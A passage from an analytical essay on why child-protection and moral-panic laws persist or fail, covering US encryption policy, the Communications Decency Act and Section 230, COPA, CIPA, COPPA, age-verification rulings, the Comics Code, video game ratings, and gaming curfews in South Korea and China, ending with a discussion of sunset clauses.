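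The government already knew about the weaknesses. EPIC's *Politico: US knew of 'perilous' telco vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes a 2022 federal report that described hostile access to American networks, combined with illegally obtained data, as the largest threat to subscribers' communications. The report became public only in November 2026, after EPIC sued for it.

### Whether "moral panic" fits

Export limits on encryption began as a Cold War security policy, not a moral panic, and for decades few people outside government paid attention to them. Public fears became important in the 1990s, when companies wanted the limits removed. Louis Freeh, the FBI director, repeatedly warned Congress that drug dealers, terrorists and child abusers would use strong encryption to hide their activities. Timothy May, a campaigner for private communication, mocked such lists as the "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse".

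The push for encryption controls fits Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria for a moral panic poorly. There was hostility, because officials invoked villains the public already feared. But concern was strongest among officials, and there was no consensus, since software companies, civil liberties groups and many members of both parties opposed the controls. The worry was not volatile either. Police have made much the same argument for thirty years, and it is now part of the debate over the European Union's rules on scanning private messages for child abuse images.

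Disproportion is harder to judge. The strongest argument for CALEA is that it aimed to preserve an existing power. Judges could already approve wiretaps, and police had relied on them against organised crime, but digital switching and mobile phones threatened to make them impossible to carry out. The Act also does not require a carrier to decrypt messages unless the carrier provided the encryption and holds the key. Without wiretaps, police may turn to informants or to hacking suspects' phones, which can be at least as intrusive.

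Some of the warnings about encryption can be checked against the yearly wiretap figures that US courts publish. Until 2012, the courts had no report of encryption stopping investigators from reading what they intercepted. The figures may understate the problem, because police have little reason to request a wiretap on a service they know they cannot read. Encryption also became far more common after 2014, when phone makers began to switch it on by default.

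The FBI has also overstated how many phones and other devices it could not open. It gave a figure of nearly 7,800 for 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted some devices more than once. The Washington Post put the true figure at between 1,000 and 2,000, which is still a substantial number of investigations.

The Salt Typhoon hacks made the risks of limiting encryption easier to see. In December 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. The companies that carry these messages cannot read them, so they cannot give their contents to police.

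## What courts struck down and left standing in internet decency laws

Courts can strike down a rule as unconstitutional even when police forces, companies and old software would otherwise keep it in place after the alarm behind it has passed. Between 1996 and 2000 the US Congress passed four laws to protect children on the internet. Two of them made it a crime to publish certain material, and judges blocked those bans. The other two laws, which regulate data collection and library funding, are still in force. So is Section 230, a provision of the first law that shields websites from lawsuits, and Congress has found it very hard to change.

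### The Senate vote and the cyberporn cover

Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, introduced the Communications Decency Act on 1 February 1995, according to a timeline by the digital rights group EFF. When the Senate debated it on 14 June, Exon read out a prayer about people "littering this information superhighway" with pornography. He also invited colleagues to look at a "little blue book" of pictures downloaded from the internet (Thaler, 1995, *From the Senate floor*). The book is a good example of the availability heuristic, because it showed that such pictures existed but not how often children came across them. Senator Patrick Leahy proposed studying the internet first, but the Senate barely discussed the idea and adopted Exon's measure by 84 votes to 16.

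Time magazine's "cyberporn" cover story appeared later that month, dated 3 July. It reported a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. The Congressional Record's *Cyberporn* (1995) shows Senator Chuck Grassley telling the Senate on 26 June that, according to the study, 83.5 per cent of 900,000 images on the internet were pornographic.

Grassley had misunderstood the figures. Mike Godwin, a lawyer at EFF, pointed out that most of Rimm's data came from 68 adult bulletin boards, private services that sold pictures to customers. ClariNews (1995) reported that on Usenet, a large network of discussion groups, Rimm had classed only 3 per cent of messages as pornographic images. Donna Hoffman, a professor at Vanderbilt University, had warned Time's reporter about the study's methods before publication, according to EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*. Twenty years later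 the reporter called the story his worst "by far".

That reporter, Elmer-DeWitt (2015), also suggests in *Finding Marty Rimm* that Exon had seen some of Rimm's findings early. Even if he had, the study cannot explain the vote, because Exon introduced the bill in February and the Senate voted before most people could have heard of the study. It mainly gave supporters of new laws a striking number to cite afterwards.

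The Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, called Exon's amendment "clearly a violation of free speech", and on 4 August the House voted 420 to 4 for an alternative by Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden that encouraged websites and parents to do the filtering themselves. The negotiators who merged the two chambers' bills kept both provisions. In December the House negotiators chose the word "indecent" over the narrower "harmful to minors", by 17 votes to 16. President Clinton signed the result on 8 February 1996 as part of a large telecommunications law.

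### Why the indecency ban fell

The Act made it a crime to knowingly send an "obscene or indecent" message to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material where someone under 18 could see it. Either crime carried up to two years in prison. Publishers had a defence if they checked ages with a credit card or an adult access code, or took other effective steps to keep children out.

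Twenty plaintiffs, led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), sued on the day Clinton signed the Act. A week later a judge suspended the ban on indecent messages, and in June a panel of three judges blocked both bans. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the panel's decision in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven justices, accepted that protecting children was a legitimate aim but found that the Act suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. Examples of that speech included a museum's nude photographs and safer sex advice in street language.

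The Act did not define "indecent", covered unpaid speakers as well as businesses, and did not allow for parental consent. Its defence for publishers who checked ages helped few of them, because the trial judges had found that there was no effective way to check ages in email, newsgroups or chat rooms, and many free websites could not afford credit card checks. The government also had not shown that filtering software on home computers would work less well than a ban.

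Congress's haste also counted against the law. The Court noted that Congress had made no detailed findings and held no hearings on the provisions before the Senate adopted them. Leahy had complained that the Senate "went in willy-nilly". Congress had been just as hasty with the crack penalties in 1986, but federal courts repeatedly upheld those because judges require much less justification for a prison term than for a limit on speech.

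The justices struck out the words "or indecent" but left in place the ban on sending obscene material to minors. Section 230 was not part of the case.

### How Section 230 outlived the Act around it

Section 230 dealt with a problem that two court rulings had created. In 1991 a judge found that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory post, because it did not review what users wrote. In May 1995 another judge held that its competitor Prodigy could be responsible, because it did review posts. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not reviewing posts.

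Cox and Wyden's provision says that nobody may treat a website as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. It also protects websites that remove objectionable material in good faith. Critics sometimes describe it as half of a bargain that became lopsided when the Court struck down the other half. Cox disagrees. Above the Law's *Author Of Section 230 Chris Cox Says All The Critics Are Wrong* (2020) presents his account, in which the provision was a rebuke to Exon. The Supreme Court's opinion supports Cox, because it describes the provision as a substitute for Exon's amendment and explains that Congress enacted both.

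In November 1997 a federal appeals court read the protection broadly. An anonymous America Online user had posted offensive advertisements about the Oklahoma City bombing that listed a man's telephone number. The court ruled that the man could not sue America Online, even though he had complained and the company had been slow to act. Other courts adopted this reading, and companies built businesses on it, so they now have a strong reason to defend the provision. The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, credits the provision with helping countless websites and tools to emerge over thirty years.

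Company lobbying is only part of the reason Section 230 has lasted. A majority can dislike a law without agreeing on a replacement. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) divides reform bills into those meant to make websites remove more harmful material and those meant to make them leave more lawful material up. A change that pleases one group of reformers alienates the other. Supporters of equal penalties in the 1995 debate over crack were similarly divided, with some wanting lighter sentences and others wanting harsher ones.

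Repealing Section 230 would also achieve less than some of its supporters expect, because the First Amendment protects many decisions about what to publish. But Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, conclude that the First Amendment would probably protect websites less than Section 230 does, so the companies would still have a lot to lose from repeal.

These are the main attempts to change the provision:

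| Years | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Exception for some sex trafficking claims | Law, by 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate |
| 2020 | President Trump vetoed a defence bill partly because it did not repeal Section 230 | Congress overrode the veto |
| 2019 to 2024 | Dozens of bills to narrow the protection | No further amendment |
| 2025 to 2026 | At least seven bills to reform it, attach conditions or set an expiry date | None had become law by early December 2026 |

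The 2018 exception to Section 230 was narrow and aimed at a crime nobody would defend, so it avoided the dispute over moderation. Legis1 counted seven bills on Section 230. Congress Docket's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* (2025) shows that one of them, a House bill to end the provision on a set date, had not moved past committee referral by June 2026. The California State Assembly has considered a resolution urging Congress to phase out Section 230 over two years. According to Lawfare, a growing number of bills leave the text unchanged and put new duties on websites.

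Judges have changed Section 230 more than legislators have. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over videos that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to a child, treating the recommendations as the company's own speech. In August 2026 another appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, argue that this ruling removes the law's main benefit, ending weak cases early. They are committed defenders of the law, but they are right about cost, because a small website that would eventually win may be unable to afford the case.

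### Two successors with different fates

Congress responded to the 1997 ruling with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) of 1998. It covered only material on commercial websites that was "harmful to minors", a category close to obscenity but judged by its effect on children. Violators faced fines and up to six months in prison, but publishers who checked ages had a defence.

A judge blocked COPA before it could take effect, and the case reached the Supreme Court twice. In 2004 five of the nine justices kept the block in place because filters appeared to restrict less speech than age checks. They sent the case back for a trial, where the judge found that filters blocked about 95 per cent of sexually explicit material. Filters also worked on foreign websites, which an American criminal law could hardly reach. The block became final in January 2009, when the Supreme Court declined to hear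 the government's last appeal.

The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, or CIPA, required schools and libraries to install filters if they wanted certain federal grants and discounts on internet access. Libraries challenged it and won at trial, partly because the filters also blocked many harmless pages. In 2003 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by 6 to 3. In the leading opinion, Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that Congress may decide what its money pays for, and that a library could refuse the money and leave its computers unfiltered. Two other justices relied more on adults' ability to ask librarians to turn the filter off.

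The same nine justices decided the cases on the Decency Act, CIPA and COPA, so changes in the Court's membership cannot explain the different results. Justices Anthony Kennedy and Clarence Thomas voted to uphold CIPA's library filters in 2003 and against COPA a year later, so the design of the law seems to have mattered, at least to them.

Few libraries could comfortably give up the discounts, so they had less choice than Rehnquist suggested. CIPA's survival also does not show that it works, because the justices considered whether Congress could attach the condition, and no later deadline required anyone to measure whether the filters protected children.

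### How 13 became the internet's minimum age

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) was part of the same 1998 spending package as COPA. It requires websites to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to websites aimed at children and to any other website whose operator actually knows that a user is under 13.

The age cutoff of 13 was a compromise. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, recommended parental consent for children aged 12 and under. The original Senate bill would also have required websites to notify the parents of young teenagers. The sponsors removed that requirement after civil liberties groups objected that it could stop teenagers from seeking information about topics like birth control or abuse. Edward Markey, who sponsored the House version, told The Wall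 Street Journal in 2019 that he had wanted 16 and thought even then that 13 was too young. Social media hardly existed at the time, so nobody involved was deciding when a child was ready for it.

Getting parents' consent costs money, so Facebook and most other social networks banned children under 13 in their terms of use. They applied those terms in most countries, which spread the American age limit to places where American law doesn't apply. The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, sets the age of consent to data processing at 16 but lets member states lower it to 13, and many have.

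Children got around the limit by giving false ages. In 2011 danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. More than half of the parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account. Of those, 82 per cent had known when the child signed up and 76 per cent had helped. The true share of 12-year-olds with accounts may have been higher, because parents could not report accounts they didn't know about.

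A false age also stays with the account, so a nine-year-old who claims to be 13 will appear to be 18 at age 14 and lose the protections that websites give teenagers. In 2022 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an adult's age on it. COPPA gives companies little reason to correct this, because its requirements apply to a general-audience website only when the operator knows the child's real age.

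COPPA has had some effect on data collection, which is what it regulates. Google agreed to pay $170 million in 2019 over YouTube's collection of data from children. The age of 13 is closer to lock-in, since one of COPPA's authors thought it too low. By August 2026 the Senate had passed a bill to extend online privacy protections to teenagers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026). Another bill, the Kids Off Social Media Act, would ban accounts for children under 13, turning the companies' convention into federal law. Governments that have banned social media accounts for under-16s have broken with that convention.

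### Paxton and the return of age checks

In 2023 Texas passed a law requiring commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of a site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. A pornography industry group, the Free Speech Coalition, sued Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general. The Supreme Court upheld the law by 6 to 3 on 27 June 2025.

The outcome of *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* depended on how much justification the Court required. Under strict scrutiny, which the Court had applied to the Decency Act and COPA, a government must prove that its law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim, and it usually loses. In *Paxton* the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the aim be important and that the law not burden much more speech than necessary. The existence of a milder alternative, such as filters, therefore no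 longer decided the case.

Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that minors have no right to see this material and that the burden on adults was incidental. He called proving one's age a "modest burden" (Howe 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*). He distinguished the older laws because they banned speech and offered age checks only as a defence. Under the Texas law, the state must itself prove that a website did not check ages.

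That difference helps a defendant in court, but it is small in practice. A commercial pornography website could have complied with COPA by checking ages, and it must check them under the Texas law. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the Texas law is a content-based restriction on speech that adults have a right to see, which normally calls for strict scrutiny. The change of test probably mattered more than the wording of the laws.

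Age-check technology had also changed. By 2025 many businesses checked ages online, and the majority pointed to these established methods. Exon had argued after the first ruling against the Decency Act that the finding about age checks was faulty, because people could redesign the internet. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who agreed with most of the 1997 decision, also thought it might one day be possible to keep children out of adult areas online. But Thomas was the only justice left from 1997, so we can't tell from this case whether new technology or new judges made the difference.

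By late November 2026, 27 states required age checks on adult websites, according to State of Surveillance's *Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State (2026)* (2026), a privacy guide that earns commission on products it links to. Twenty states have passed laws limiting minors' access to social media, according to Cortright's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Enforce Law* (2026).

The social media laws are legally weaker, because most of what they keep from minors is speech that minors have a right to see. Trial judges have blocked most of the ones companies have challenged. Appeals courts have been more favorable to the laws. One allowed Florida to enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14 while the case continues, and another rejected a broad challenge to Ohio's parental consent law, although the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. The Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce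 a similar law for now, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional.

Texas has gone further, requiring app stores to verify every user's age and get parents' consent before a minor downloads an app. A judge blocked the law in December 2025, but an appeals court lifted the block in June 2026. AP's *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing a law requiring age verification* (2026) reports that Justice Samuel Alito declined to restore the block. In June 2026, the U.S. House passed the KIDS Act, which would require age checks on some adult websites. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes a competing Senate bill as an obstacle.

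### Which designs survive in court

| Law | Method | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decency Act, 1996 | Ban on indecent material that minors could see | Prison | Struck down in 1997 |
| COPA, 1998 | Ban on commercial material harmful to minors, with age checks as a defence | Prison and fines | Blocked from the start; dead in 2009 |
| COPPA, 1998 | Parental consent for collecting data | Civil fines on companies | In force |
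| CIPA, 2000 | Filters as a condition of federal money | Loss of the money | Upheld in 2003 |
| Texas age checks, 2023 | Age checks by commercial pornography websites | Civil fines on companies | Upheld in 2025 |

Conditions on funding look least likely to be struck down, because offering money for following a rule does not forbid anyone to speak. Duties on companies also do well when they concern something other than speech, as COPPA's do. Criminal bans do worst. The threat of prison makes cautious people withhold lawful material, which was one reason the Court worried about the Decency Act's vague wording.

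Five laws are too few to support a precise rule, and some cases don't fit a simple one. California's ban on selling violent video games to minors carried only civil fines on businesses, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2011 because the games were protected speech. COPA's definition was about as narrow as the Texas law's, and courts still blocked it. A narrow definition seems to help a law survive but not to guarantee it.

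Exempting some kinds of content to narrow a law can also get it blocked. Virginia limited children under 16 to an hour a day on each social media service unless a parent agreed otherwise, but exempted services devoted mainly to news, sports or entertainment. A trial judge held that these exemptions made the law depend on the content of speech, applied strict scrutiny, and blocked it. Laws that define the services they cover by their features, as Florida's does with addictive design, have fared better on appeal.

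Early court challenges also kept the overturned laws from gaining defenders. No company had to build an age-checking system for COPA, so none lost business when courts struck it down. The Texas law and the laws modeled on it have created customers for age-checking firms. If a later Court returned to the stricter test, those firms would have a reason to lobby for replacement laws.

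## When industry codes outlast laws on comics and video games

Industry codes can outlast laws because the First Amendment limits what governments do but leaves companies free to choose what they sell. Courts can therefore strike down a law restricting comics or video games, but not a restriction the industry adopts itself. American comic book publishers adopted their own rules in 1954 and video game publishers did so in 1994, both to head off legislation. The comics rules lasted 56 years and the game ratings are still in use, while courts struck down a series of laws on the same subjects.

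### How a threatened law becomes a private rule

The process starts with a credible threat, such as a congressional hearing or a bill. The companies form an association, write a code and pay reviewers to apply it. Shops and distributors then agree to carry only approved products, because they can point to the seal of approval when parents complain. A publisher who ignores the code then loses customers, even if legislators have moved on. Hollywood studios did much the same with the film code they enforced from 1934 to 1968, and AI companies have made voluntary commitments under similar pressure.

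Nobody outside the association has a vote on the rules. A legislature could override them only by ordering shops to sell things they had chosen not to stock, which would also raise First Amendment problems.

Courts have some power over industry codes and informal government pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from sending distributors lists of objectionable books and hinting at prosecution. American broadcasters dropped their television code in the early 1980s after the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit over its limits on advertising. But courts have little to forbid when senators only hold a hearing and complain.

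### The Comics Code

In 1953 Americans bought 6.5 comic books per person, and more than 90 per cent of children read them, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*. Teachers, judges and librarians had been complaining about comics since the 1940s. Some publishers adopted a code in 1948, but most of the large ones stayed out or soon left. Shops sold comics without the code's seal, so the code had almost no effect.

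The alarm peaked in 1954. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which used case studies of young patients to blame comics for delinquency, and a Senate subcommittee held televised hearings. When a senator showed the publisher William Gaines a cover with a woman's severed head, Gaines defended it as good taste for a horror comic. That autumn most publishers formed a new association and adopted the Comics Code. The senators reported in 1955 that they opposed government censorship and expected the industry to police itself, and Congress never passed a law on comics.

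The historian Amy Kiste Nyberg explains that reviewers paid by the industry read each comic before publication and gave a seal to those that followed the Code. The Code banned vampires, kept the words "horror" and "terror" out of titles and required good to triumph over evil. This time wholesalers enforced the Code by refusing comics without the seal.

The Code nearly destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics, according to *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), published by the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, which campaigns against censorship. The historian David Hajdu estimated that the number of titles on sale fell from about 650 in 1954 to 250 in 1956. Television was also spreading into American homes, so the Code probably doesn't explain the whole decline. But Gaines's company gave up its horror and crime titles almost at once and soon published only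 *Mad*, a magazine the Code did not cover. Dell, the largest publisher, never joined, and shops went on selling its Disney comics without a seal. The Code was therefore compulsory mainly for publishers that shops did not already trust.

The Library of Congress opened Wertham's papers to researchers in 2010, and the library scholar Carol Tilley compared his case notes with his book. *Seducing the Innocent* (Tilley, 2012) showed that Wertham had altered what children said and left out other causes of their behaviour. He presented the words of one 15-year-old as if they came from five different boys. He blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old girl he had never met, without mentioning that she belonged to a gang and had a reading disability. Tilley's findings discredit the best-known evidence that comics did harm, though they don't prove that comics were harmless.

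Tilley's article came out a year after the Code ended, so it had no part in ending it. The rules had weakened because publishers found other ways to reach readers. In 1971, at the suggestion of a federal health agency, Marvel published a Spider-Man story against drug abuse. The Code did not allow stories about drugs, so Marvel sold it without the seal, and the association loosened the rules. It loosened them again in 1989. Specialist comic shops, which spread from the 1970s, bought directly from publishers and did not require the seal. Syracuse University Libraries' *The Comics Code Authority* lists such changes in distribution among the reasons for the Code's decline. According to Gravett's *Seal of Approval*, Marvel left in 2001 and the last members, DC and Archie, left in 2011.

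By comparison, a Los Angeles County ban on selling crime comics to children lasted only until 1959, when California's highest court struck it down.

### Game ratings and the state laws

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*, in which a player could tear out an opponent's heart. They then introduced a bill to set up a federal ratings commission unless the industry rated its own games. Publishers founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, and the bill did not advance.

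The board gives each game an age category, such as M for 17 and over or Adults Only for 18 and over. Console makers do not allow unrated games on their machines, and most large chains will not stock games rated Adults Only. In 2005 the board moved *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* into that category after players unlocked a hidden sex scene, and major chains took the game off their shelves.

The ratings restrict much less than the Comics Code did, because publishers can still make and sell violent games. There is also good evidence that shops apply them. When the Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied children into shops to buy M-rated games, 85 per cent succeeded in 2000 but only 13 per cent in 2010. If the aim is to let parents decide, the ratings' survival looks more like justified persistence than lock-in.

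In the 2000s Illinois, Michigan, Louisiana and Oklahoma passed laws setting age limits on game sales, and federal judges blocked each one. A Minnesota law would have fined children $25 for buying or renting a game that the board had rated M or Adults Only. Judges blocked that law too, but shops could still refuse to sell or rent those games to children.

In 2005, California passed a law that banned the sale of violent games to anyone under 18, required a separate label and set fines of up to $1,000. According to Justia's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn*, trade groups had planned their lawsuit before the governor signed the bill, because they thought a competing rating system would hurt them economically. The lawsuit was partly meant to protect the ratings that publishers had created a decade earlier to avoid a law.

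The Supreme Court struck down the California law by 7 to 2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion treated games as protected speech and found no American tradition of keeping violent stories from children. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* quotes the ruling that a state may not "restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". The law also failed partly because, as Scalia pointed out, the industry's own ratings already did much of what California wanted.

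Two of the seven justices objected only that the law was too vague, and might have accepted a clearer one. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented because he thought the evidence of harm was strong enough. Justice Thomas, who later wrote the *Paxton* opinion on age checks, dissented because he thought publishers had no right to speak to minors without going through their parents.

### How much violent games affect aggression

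Researchers on both sides report small effects, and they mostly disagree about how small the effects are and whether they matter outside a laboratory. They usually express an effect as a correlation, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly.

California relied on research by Craig Anderson, who with colleagues published the best-known review that found harm. Christopher Ferguson, a critic of that research, reviewed the evidence again five years later. Anna Prescott and colleagues, and then Aaron Drummond and colleagues, reviewed only studies that followed the same young people over time.

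| Review | Studies | Effect | Of 100 heavier players of violent games, number more aggressive than the typical child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2010 | 136 papers of all kinds | 0.19 | 56 |
| Ferguson, 2015 | 101 studies of all kinds | 0.06 | 52 |
| Prescott and colleagues, 2018 | 24 studies over time | 0.08 | 53 |
| Drummond and colleagues, 2020 | 28 studies over time | 0.06 | 52 |

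The last column would show 50 if games made no difference. The column is a rough conversion that treats every effect as a simple correlation. "Heavier players" are children who play violent games more than the typical child does.

Researchers who take the effect seriously argue that it remains after allowing for how aggressive the children were at the start, and that a small effect could add up across many millions of players. Critics reply that unmeasured differences between families could produce correlations this small. They also object to laboratory measures of aggression, such as how loud a noise someone chooses to play to a stranger. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed Anderson's data in 2017 and concluded that the effect in experiments was much smaller after allowing for journals' preference for positive results. In 2019, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no link in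 a survey of about 1,000 British teenagers and their carers, using methods they had announced in advance.

The American Psychological Association said in 2020 that violent games have a small, reliable link with behaviour such as yelling and pushing, but that there is too little evidence to connect them with violent crime. That seems a fair summary, although the reliability of the link is still in dispute. The evidence gives very little support to the fear of serious violence that led to the state laws.

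### South Korea's midnight curfew

American politicians mostly argued about which games children play, but the South Korean and Chinese governments also restricted playing hours. In April 2011 the South Korean parliament banned companies from providing online games to children under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. The ban, known as the shutdown law or the Cinderella law, took effect that November. The Constitutional Court upheld it in 2014.

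The law was supposed to protect children's sleep and reduce addiction. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used about 244,000 responses to a national survey from 2011 to 2015 to compare children aged 15 or below with older teenagers, whom the curfew did not cover. In 2012 the curfew cut the younger group's internet use by 3.6 minutes a day. By 2014 the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the study found no change in sleep or internet addiction in any year. The survey measured all internet use, so it would have missed children who switched from games to videos, but those children would not have slept more either.

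The curfew also suffered from policy drift, because it covered computer games but not the phone games that children increasingly played instead. In 2021, Microsoft moved *Minecraft*, a popular children's game, to an account system that accepted only adults in South Korea, because the company had not built a separate system to apply the curfew. Teenagers petitioned the president's office, and members of parliament proposed repeal bills, according to Han's *The Spark of 'Shutdown System Abolition' Ignited by Minecraft*.

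The game industry had opposed the curfew law for a decade with the support of the culture ministry, which promotes game exports. The Korea Economic Institute's *Arguments for Individual Choice Gains Traction* argues that other ministries changed their minds once the debate shifted from the industry's profits to the rights of children and parents. This is plausible, but the rise of phone games had also made the law easier to give up. The ministries gave both reasons when they announced the repeal (Bahk 2021, *Korea to lift game curfew for children*). Parliament repealed the curfew on 11 November 2021, effective 1 January 2022 (ungovr, *South Korea*).

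Parents can still ask companies to limit a child's playing hours, and online game players of every age must still verify their identity when they register. The Constitutional Court upheld the identity checks in November 2025, according to Open Net Korea's *Minors’ Digital Rights Trapped in State Paternalism* (2026). Open Net, a digital rights group that opposes the checks, warns that they threaten adults' privacy as well as children's.

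### China's limits of 2019 and 2021

In November 2019 the Chinese government limited online play by under-18s to an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned it between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In August 2021 the regulator cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and holidays only (Xinhua's *China tightens measures to prevent online gaming addiction among minors* (2021)). According to the state newspaper China Daily, the regulator said it did so because many parents had found the earlier limits too loose.

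Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, tested China's 2019 playtime rule with records of seven billion hours of play from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. They compared the 11 weeks before the rule with the 11 weeks after it, and defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. The share of accounts that played heavily rose from 0.77 to 0.88 per cent. The odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high after the rule, far below the doubling that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Belgium, Russia and Sweden had larger increases without any such rule. The researchers also found no reduction when they followed 10,000 regular players over the same weeks, or when they made the same comparison around the 2021 limits.

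A serious weakness of the study, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they did not know which players were children. Tencent, China's largest game company, said in 2020 that minors accounted for only 6.4 per cent of playing time on its games. Suppose 6 per cent of the accounts in the study belonged to minors, who were as likely as adults to play heavily. If the rule had stopped all of them from playing heavily, the overall share would have fallen only from 0.77 to 0.72 per cent, less than half the increase that the researchers dismissed as ordinary variation. Zendle and colleagues still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation, but they could hardly have detected a successful one with these data. Unity's records also come mainly from small developers, who may be less careful than Tencent about checking ages.

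Surveys that record age suggest that China's 2021 rule did reduce gaming among minors. Wang (2026), in *Restricting Video Games in China*, compared minors with people just over the age limit before and after the rule, and found that both gaming and time online fell among minors. In the working paper, Wang estimates that high school students under 18 cut their internet use by 56 minutes a day, about a fifth, and that the share who played games fell by 10 or 11 percentage points from 58 per cent. Some of this may be under-reporting, since teenagers may not admit to breaking a rule, and about a third of minors had used a parent's account to get around the limits. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, also found a fall in play among 459 rural adolescents, but had no comparison group.

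The gaming limits probably reduced play, but nobody has shown that they brought the improvements in children's health and education that officials wanted. Wang found no detectable gain in school results or physical health, no clear increase in study time, and some signs of worse mental well-being. In a separate analysis of app data, Wang found that social media and e-book use rose as gaming fell.

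### Why one limit ended and the other did not

China's limits were legally easier to remove than South Korea's curfew, because they are notices that the regulator could withdraw without a vote, while repealing the curfew needed an act of parliament. But politics mattered more than legal procedure. South Korea's game companies could campaign openly and had a ministry on their side, and teenagers could embarrass the government with a petition. In China, the companies advertise their compliance. In November 2022 the industry's association declared youth gaming addiction "basically resolved", according to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022).

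The Chinese limits also cover phones and require players to register under their real names, so they did not become obsolete as the Korean curfew did. But the two countries differ in so many ways that we cannot tell from this comparison which difference was decisive.

Failures in enforcement have led to stricter rules in China. In August 2026 the Taiwanese news site ETtoday (2026) reported that a Chinese father had sued Tencent, NetEase and other game companies because his son often played until three or four in the morning. The father asked for only 10 yuan in damages and wanted the court to make the companies stop children from borrowing adults' accounts. Such failures could also support the argument that the limits do not work and should be removed.

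The limits were still in force in the summer of 2026, when NetEase allowed minors to log in only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays (Yangtse Evening Post, 2026). Tencent added voice and age recognition to its face checks that July, according to the business site Caijing (2026). In September the internet regulator proposed limiting children under 16 to a restricted "minor mode" on social networks and some AI services (Xinhua's *China drafts guidelines to strengthen online protection for minors* (2026)). The draft would also ban under-16s from livestreaming, according to China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026). Public comments closed on 17 October.

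Other governments have also adopted limits. A Vietnamese decree that took effect in December 2024 restricts players under 18 to an hour a day on any one game. Since March 2026, Brazil has banned loot boxes, which sell players random prizes, in games children are likely to play.

Roblox, a platform for user-made games, has faced the most direct pressure. Turkey blocked it in 2024 and Russia in 2025, and several American states sued the company for failing to protect children from sexual predators. In September 2025 Roblox announced that it would adopt age ratings from the ESRB and its foreign counterparts. In January 2026 it began requiring an age check, usually a face scan, to use its chat. No American statute required these checks when Roblox introduced them, so courts had no law to strike down.

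## Whether expiry dates and evaluations end a measure

The 1986 crack penalties had no expiry date, and Congress did not order a report on them until 1994. Legislators who suspect they are acting in haste can avoid these mistakes by adding a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, or by requiring an evaluation of the law's results.

Two current measures to protect children online show how well expiry dates and evaluations work. The European Union lets companies scan private messages for child abuse material under an exemption with an expiry date. Australia requires social media companies to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. That law has no expiry date, but researchers have measured its early effects, and the government must order an independent review by December 2027.

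### What an expiry date changes

In Krehbiel's model, a policy stays in place when legislators can't agree on a replacement. An expiry date reverses this, because without an agreement the policy ends.

In the earlier example, where higher numbers mean harsher drug sentences, an alarm moved the policy from 45 to 65, and it later fell back only to 55. Suppose instead that the new law expires and the policy returns to 45. Supporters of a harsher law then need a new bill, and the lenient pivot at 40 blocks anything above 45, so the alarm leaves no lasting change.

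If the alarm was justified and everyone's views stay where it moved them, the lenient pivot is at 55 and will accept a renewal at 65. The model suggests that a sunset clause mostly removes rules that have lost support. It can also end a rule that a majority wants to keep in a milder form, since the median legislator in this example wants 50 but gets 45 when the rule expires.

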